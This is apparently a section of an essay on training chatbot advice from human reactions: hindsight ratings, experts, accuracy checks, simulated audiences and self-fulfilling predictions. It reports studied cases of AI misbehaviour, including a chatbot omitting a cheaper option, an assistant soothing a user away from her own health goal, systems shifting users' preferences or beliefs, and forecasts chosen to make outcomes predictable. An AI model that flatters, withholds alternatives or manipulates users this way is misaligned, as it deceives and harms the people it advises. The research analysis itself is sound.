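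Hindsight exposes lies about the option a user chose, but it may not reveal that the chatbot left out information about the alternatives. In another example from *RLHS*, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only A. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain. Under the utility rule, the purchase scored 0.81 because the customer had overpaid by $180.

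Telling the rater about every option would solve this, but real users seldom find out about the alternatives. A café owner who takes advice not to sign a lease never learns whether the café would have failed. Participants in the shopping study who bought nothing likewise received no new information before their second rating. Users would therefore report bad results from a model that encouraged them too often, but a model that discouraged them too often might go uncorrected.

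Waiting also takes time. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison of two strategies based on N further steps can differ from a comparison of their full consequences by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose a café brings its owner between 0 and 1 unit of benefit a month, and each month counts for a tenth less than the last, so γ = 0.9. The total can't exceed 10. A rating after a year (N = 12) could still be wrong by 2.5, because the café might collapse in its second year. After 50 months the limit is 0.05.

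Luck can still affect the reaction even after a long wait. In the shopping task, the purchase determined the outcome, but a sound café can fail because the council digs up the road. A model conditioned on the owner's delight a year later might recommend gambles that occasionally succeed, much as a Decision Transformer asked for 1 point imitated lucky gambles. A simulator can reduce this problem by averaging the owner's reaction over many possible years, while a real owner's reaction reflects only one.

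People may also misjudge which advice caused a result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this with a game in which players take recommendations from several AI advisers and learn only later how well they did.

The simulator can also predict outcomes wrongly. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because its mistakes don't depend on the conversation and so give the chatbot no reason to mislead the user. Their results with the weaker simulator support this, since utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But a simulator that is consistently too optimistic could still reward bad advice. In the café example, if 90 per cent of owners who succeed give thanks, later thanks would favour candour only while the simulator wrongly predicted success for fewer than about 65 per cent of bad plans. Random errors could be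 fairly common without reaching that rate, but an optimistic simulator trained mostly on success stories might exceed it.

### Delayed ratings in everyday use

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from people using chatbots for their own purposes. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as travel, shopping and homework. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension displayed the conversation and prompted them to rate it again. Participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

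Trust in the answers fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on an answer from ChatGPT, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Some ratings rose. Another participant checked an answer about a school project against several papers and rated it more accurate.

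This is weak evidence for a general fall in trust. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust changed significantly, and only barely (p = 0.045). Homework made up 69 per cent of the recorded use, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. Rating conversations may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot affirmed things. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so the study can't show whether such feedback would improve a model's advice.

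### Experts and informed readers

A developer who can't wait for the outcome can instead ask someone better informed. For example, conditioning on acceptance by the café owner who had the previous tenant's accounts made flattery rare. The person who judges an answer doesn't have to be the person who reads it, so a developer can condition on what an owner would accept after seeing the accounts and give the resulting answer to an owner who hasn't seen them.

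An outside judge also has less reason than the owner to want good news. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts rank replies to people seeking advice online, first by overall quality and then by what would happen if the person followed the advice for several months. The second ranking focuses on consequences, but the experts still have to imagine them in advance.

Experts have biases too. Suppose an accountant has watched many cafés fail and now distrusts all of them. When the model answers questions about a sound café plan, the accountant approves 90 per cent of the discouraging answers and 30 per cent of the encouraging ones. If the model writes equal numbers of each, conditioning on the accountant's approval cuts the share of encouraging answers from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. The model would in effect be flattering the accountant. It might also learn to use terms that accountants like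 and café owners can't follow.

Some questions have no expert answer. An accountant can work out how likely the owner is to lose their savings, but whether the café is worth that risk depends on what the owner wants from life. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, suggests that tone, format and level of detail should follow the user's preferences, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information should stay the same for every user. With this division, the accountant would judge the calculation, and the owner would judge the explanation and make the decision.

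Naming an expert in a prompt doesn't have the same effect as asking one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that developers can condition a model only on observations, never directly on facts. "A qualified accountant has approved this advice" is one such observation, and it appears in advertisements for bad investments as well as in sound reports. The paper suggests adding observations that are less likely to accompany a false text, such as a reliable source and detailed analysis by other people. These make a sound answer more likely but don't guarantee one.

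### Requiring accuracy as well as acceptance

A developer can also require an answer to be both accepted and accurate. If passing an accuracy check doesn't affect whether the user accepts a given kind of answer, then

P(answer | accepted and passed) ∝ P(answer) × P(accepted | answer) × P(passed | answer)

How much this helps depends on what the check covers. The table compares two invented checks, using the example of the first café owner, who cannot verify the forecast. The thorough check tests whether the answer gives an accurate picture of the plan. An answer that praises the menu and leaves out the rent usually passes the narrow check, which detects only false statements.

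| Kind of answer | Share with acceptance alone | Pass thorough check | Resulting share | Pass narrow check | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 58.8% | 95% | 78.8% | 95% | 60.1% |
| Flattering | 17.6% | 5% | 1.2% | 90% | 17.1% |
| Vague | 23.5% | 60% | 19.9% | 90% | 22.8% |

The thorough check almost eliminates flattery, while the narrow check has little effect because it misses omissions. It would also have missed the chatbots' bias toward sponsored books.

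A thorough accuracy check can also fail when conditioning is repeated. If the same twentieth of flattering answers always passes, flattery is at 1.2 per cent after one round, 13 per cent after five and 75 per cent after ten, because the owner still prefers the flattering answers that get through. The check has to be independent of the owner's taste, and the developer has to keep looking for the answers it misses.

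The social network X combines checking with public approval in its Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how a language model drafts a note after assessing the post's accuracy, checking sources and verifying images or video. If a draft fails, the system tries again up to ten times. Contributors then rate the published note, and their ratings determine whether it is labelled "helpful". The scoring favours notes that people with differing viewpoints find helpful, so a note that pleases only one side should do poorly.

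The more drafts are checked, the more likely it is that a wrong one gets through. If every draft about a post were wrong and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the check, at least one of ten would pass about 40 per cent of the time. Human raters might still reject a draft that passed.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86 per cent growth in the number of notes that raters found helpful and X showed broadly. The system can evidently produce notes that people accept, but the growth figure doesn't measure how many are true. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training models directly on community ratings. The system would then rely more on the raters' judgement, which would make a separate accuracy check more important.

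The two conditions can conflict. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs to estimate how a health coach that always used its software tools would compare with one that never did. The coach that always used them would have a higher objective score for three of four groups of users, but two of those three groups would be less satisfied. A developer who required satisfaction as well might have to give up some of the gain or explain the better advice more clearly.

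### Simulating readers

Predicting a reaction can help a writer make a message clearer. In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write messages and test them on a simulated audience. The model first suggests several pieces of advice for the situation, including an unconventional one, and writes 30 messages based on different combinations of this advice. It then plays members of the audience, compares the messages in pairs and picks the one that wins most often.

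The researchers tested it on eight situations, such as an airline's statement after a crash and an argument between spouses. They had 652 people rate, from 0 to 10, how much each message would help or hurt the speaker's goal. The system's choices averaged 6.44, against 5.89 when GPT-4 reasoned before writing a single message and 5.50 when it wrote one directly. In five situations, people clearly preferred the messages the simulated audience had preferred. Agreement was below chance in the two dating situations, at 41 and 43 per cent.

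These ratings measured success for the speaker, not clarity or truth. In one situation, a teenager thinks a jacket looks bad on his date but wants her to enjoy herself, and one of the messages tells her the jacket brings out the sparkle in her eyes. In another, a company wants to sell as many phones as possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could improve phishing emails.

In another test, GPT-4 predicted which of two Reddit comments got more votes. On a legal advice forum, it was right 70 per cent of the time when it simulated an ordinary reader and 76 per cent when it simulated one who liked funny comments. On a social science forum with strict rules about evidence, simulating the reader who liked funny comments reduced accuracy from 79 per cent to 62. With 100 examples per forum, the improvement on the legal forum could be due to chance. Even if it wasn't, a more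 accurate simulated audience may just be better at predicting preferences that have nothing to do with good advice.

A developer could use the same method to make answers clearer by asking the simulated readers a different question. Each reader would see an answer about the café and then say whether the forecast sales cover the rent. An answer's score would be the share of readers who got this right. Suppose readers get it right after 80 per cent of candid answers, 20 per cent of vague ones and no flattering ones. Conditioning on a correct reply would raise the share of candid answers from 60 to 89 per cent and eliminate flattering ones. It would also favour candid answers that explain the shortfall well over those that obscure it with jargon.

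This target is hard to meet with praise, because an answer scores nothing if the reader feels encouraged but misses the shortfall. But the developer must already know the correct reply, and a simulated reader may understand terms that a real café owner doesn't. The answer could also mislead the owner about something the question leaves out, such as the length of the lease.

### People who have changed their minds

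Hindsight can correct a person's false belief about the outcome, but the person's preferences may also change. The definition of utility in *RLHS* assumes they stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens without this assumption.

In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it keeps encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feeling happy about it, and approving of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start. Waiting longer for her rating wouldn't reveal a problem, because her approval is sincere.

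In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates them at +100. If he rates each step as it happens, three steps of exposure score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so influencing him produces a net gain. If he rates every step at the end, the first step also scores +100 and the total is 300, so influencing him produces a gain from the first step. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe retrospective approval as giving the system "carte blanche" to influence people.

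They also show that waiting longer before measuring the reaction can help or harm. A headline that promises too much gets a click but later loses the reader's trust, and a longer wait captures the lost trust. But it also gives a system time to influence people in ways that wouldn't work within a single conversation.

Relying on the person's original preferences also has problems. A therapy chatbot that did so might reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking because the patient endorsed them at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules, including one that trusts a single privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have without cognitive biases. Someone has to choose that set. A stricter rule allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person, before or after, would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out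 showing Bob the theories, but in many cases it permits only inaction. Each of the eight rules either permits some influence that seems wrong or prevents too much.

Chatbots may already be changing whom people prefer to ask for advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking language models for advice felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Users of two of the three versions tested had also become less comfortable asking people. Those changes might reflect good advice, but if these users later rated the chatbot as better than a friend, their rating would partly reflect a preference the chatbot had helped create. Gârbacea calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually moves users toward its own aims and then appears to serve their wishes.

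One partial safeguard is to have users say in advance what good advice would achieve, then judge the advice by that standard as well as by their later opinion. A café owner might write, "Tell me if I'm likely to lose my savings." If the owner lost them and was still grateful for the advice, the developer would have a reason to look more closely. The conflict between the earlier standard and the later opinion wouldn't show which to trust, since people can learn from failure and change their priorities for good reasons.

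### Predictions that people read

A predicted reaction can also come true because someone reads the prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model that forecasts falling share prices. Investors who trust the forecast sell their shares, and prices fall.

More than one prediction can be correct in this sense. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict a café's chance of success, and lends only if the prediction is above 50 per cent. The café has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding with a loan and a 5 per cent chance without one. A prediction of 70 per cent is accurate because it leads the bank to lend, and a prediction of 5 per cent is also accurate because it leads the bank to refuse.

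A model trained for accuracy could even prefer the worse outcome, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than likely success. Under a common scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, an accurate forecast of a 70 per cent chance of success scores −0.61 on average, while one of 5 per cent scores a better −0.20. The paper warns that a capable model might choose predictions that make the world more predictable, whether or not people benefit. It adds that ordinary training on past data gives no direct incentive for this, because the model's predictions couldn't have influenced that data. It is uncertain how such a model would behave once people began acting on its predictions.

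Predicted audience reactions can have a similar effect without such planning. If a website promotes the answers that a model predicts readers will love, more people will see and love them. Displaying "most owners found this reassuring" beside advice about a lease might also reassure the next owner. The prediction would then look accurate partly because of how the website used it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers having people commit to ignoring a prediction whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and asking the model to predict what would happen in that case. It is pessimistic that this would be enough for very powerful models, partly because other AI systems might still anticipate the prediction and act on it. A simpler version could still be useful for an ordinary model that predicts reactions. The developer could hide the predictions from readers, choose a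 small random share of answers without using the predictions, and measure accuracy only on that share.
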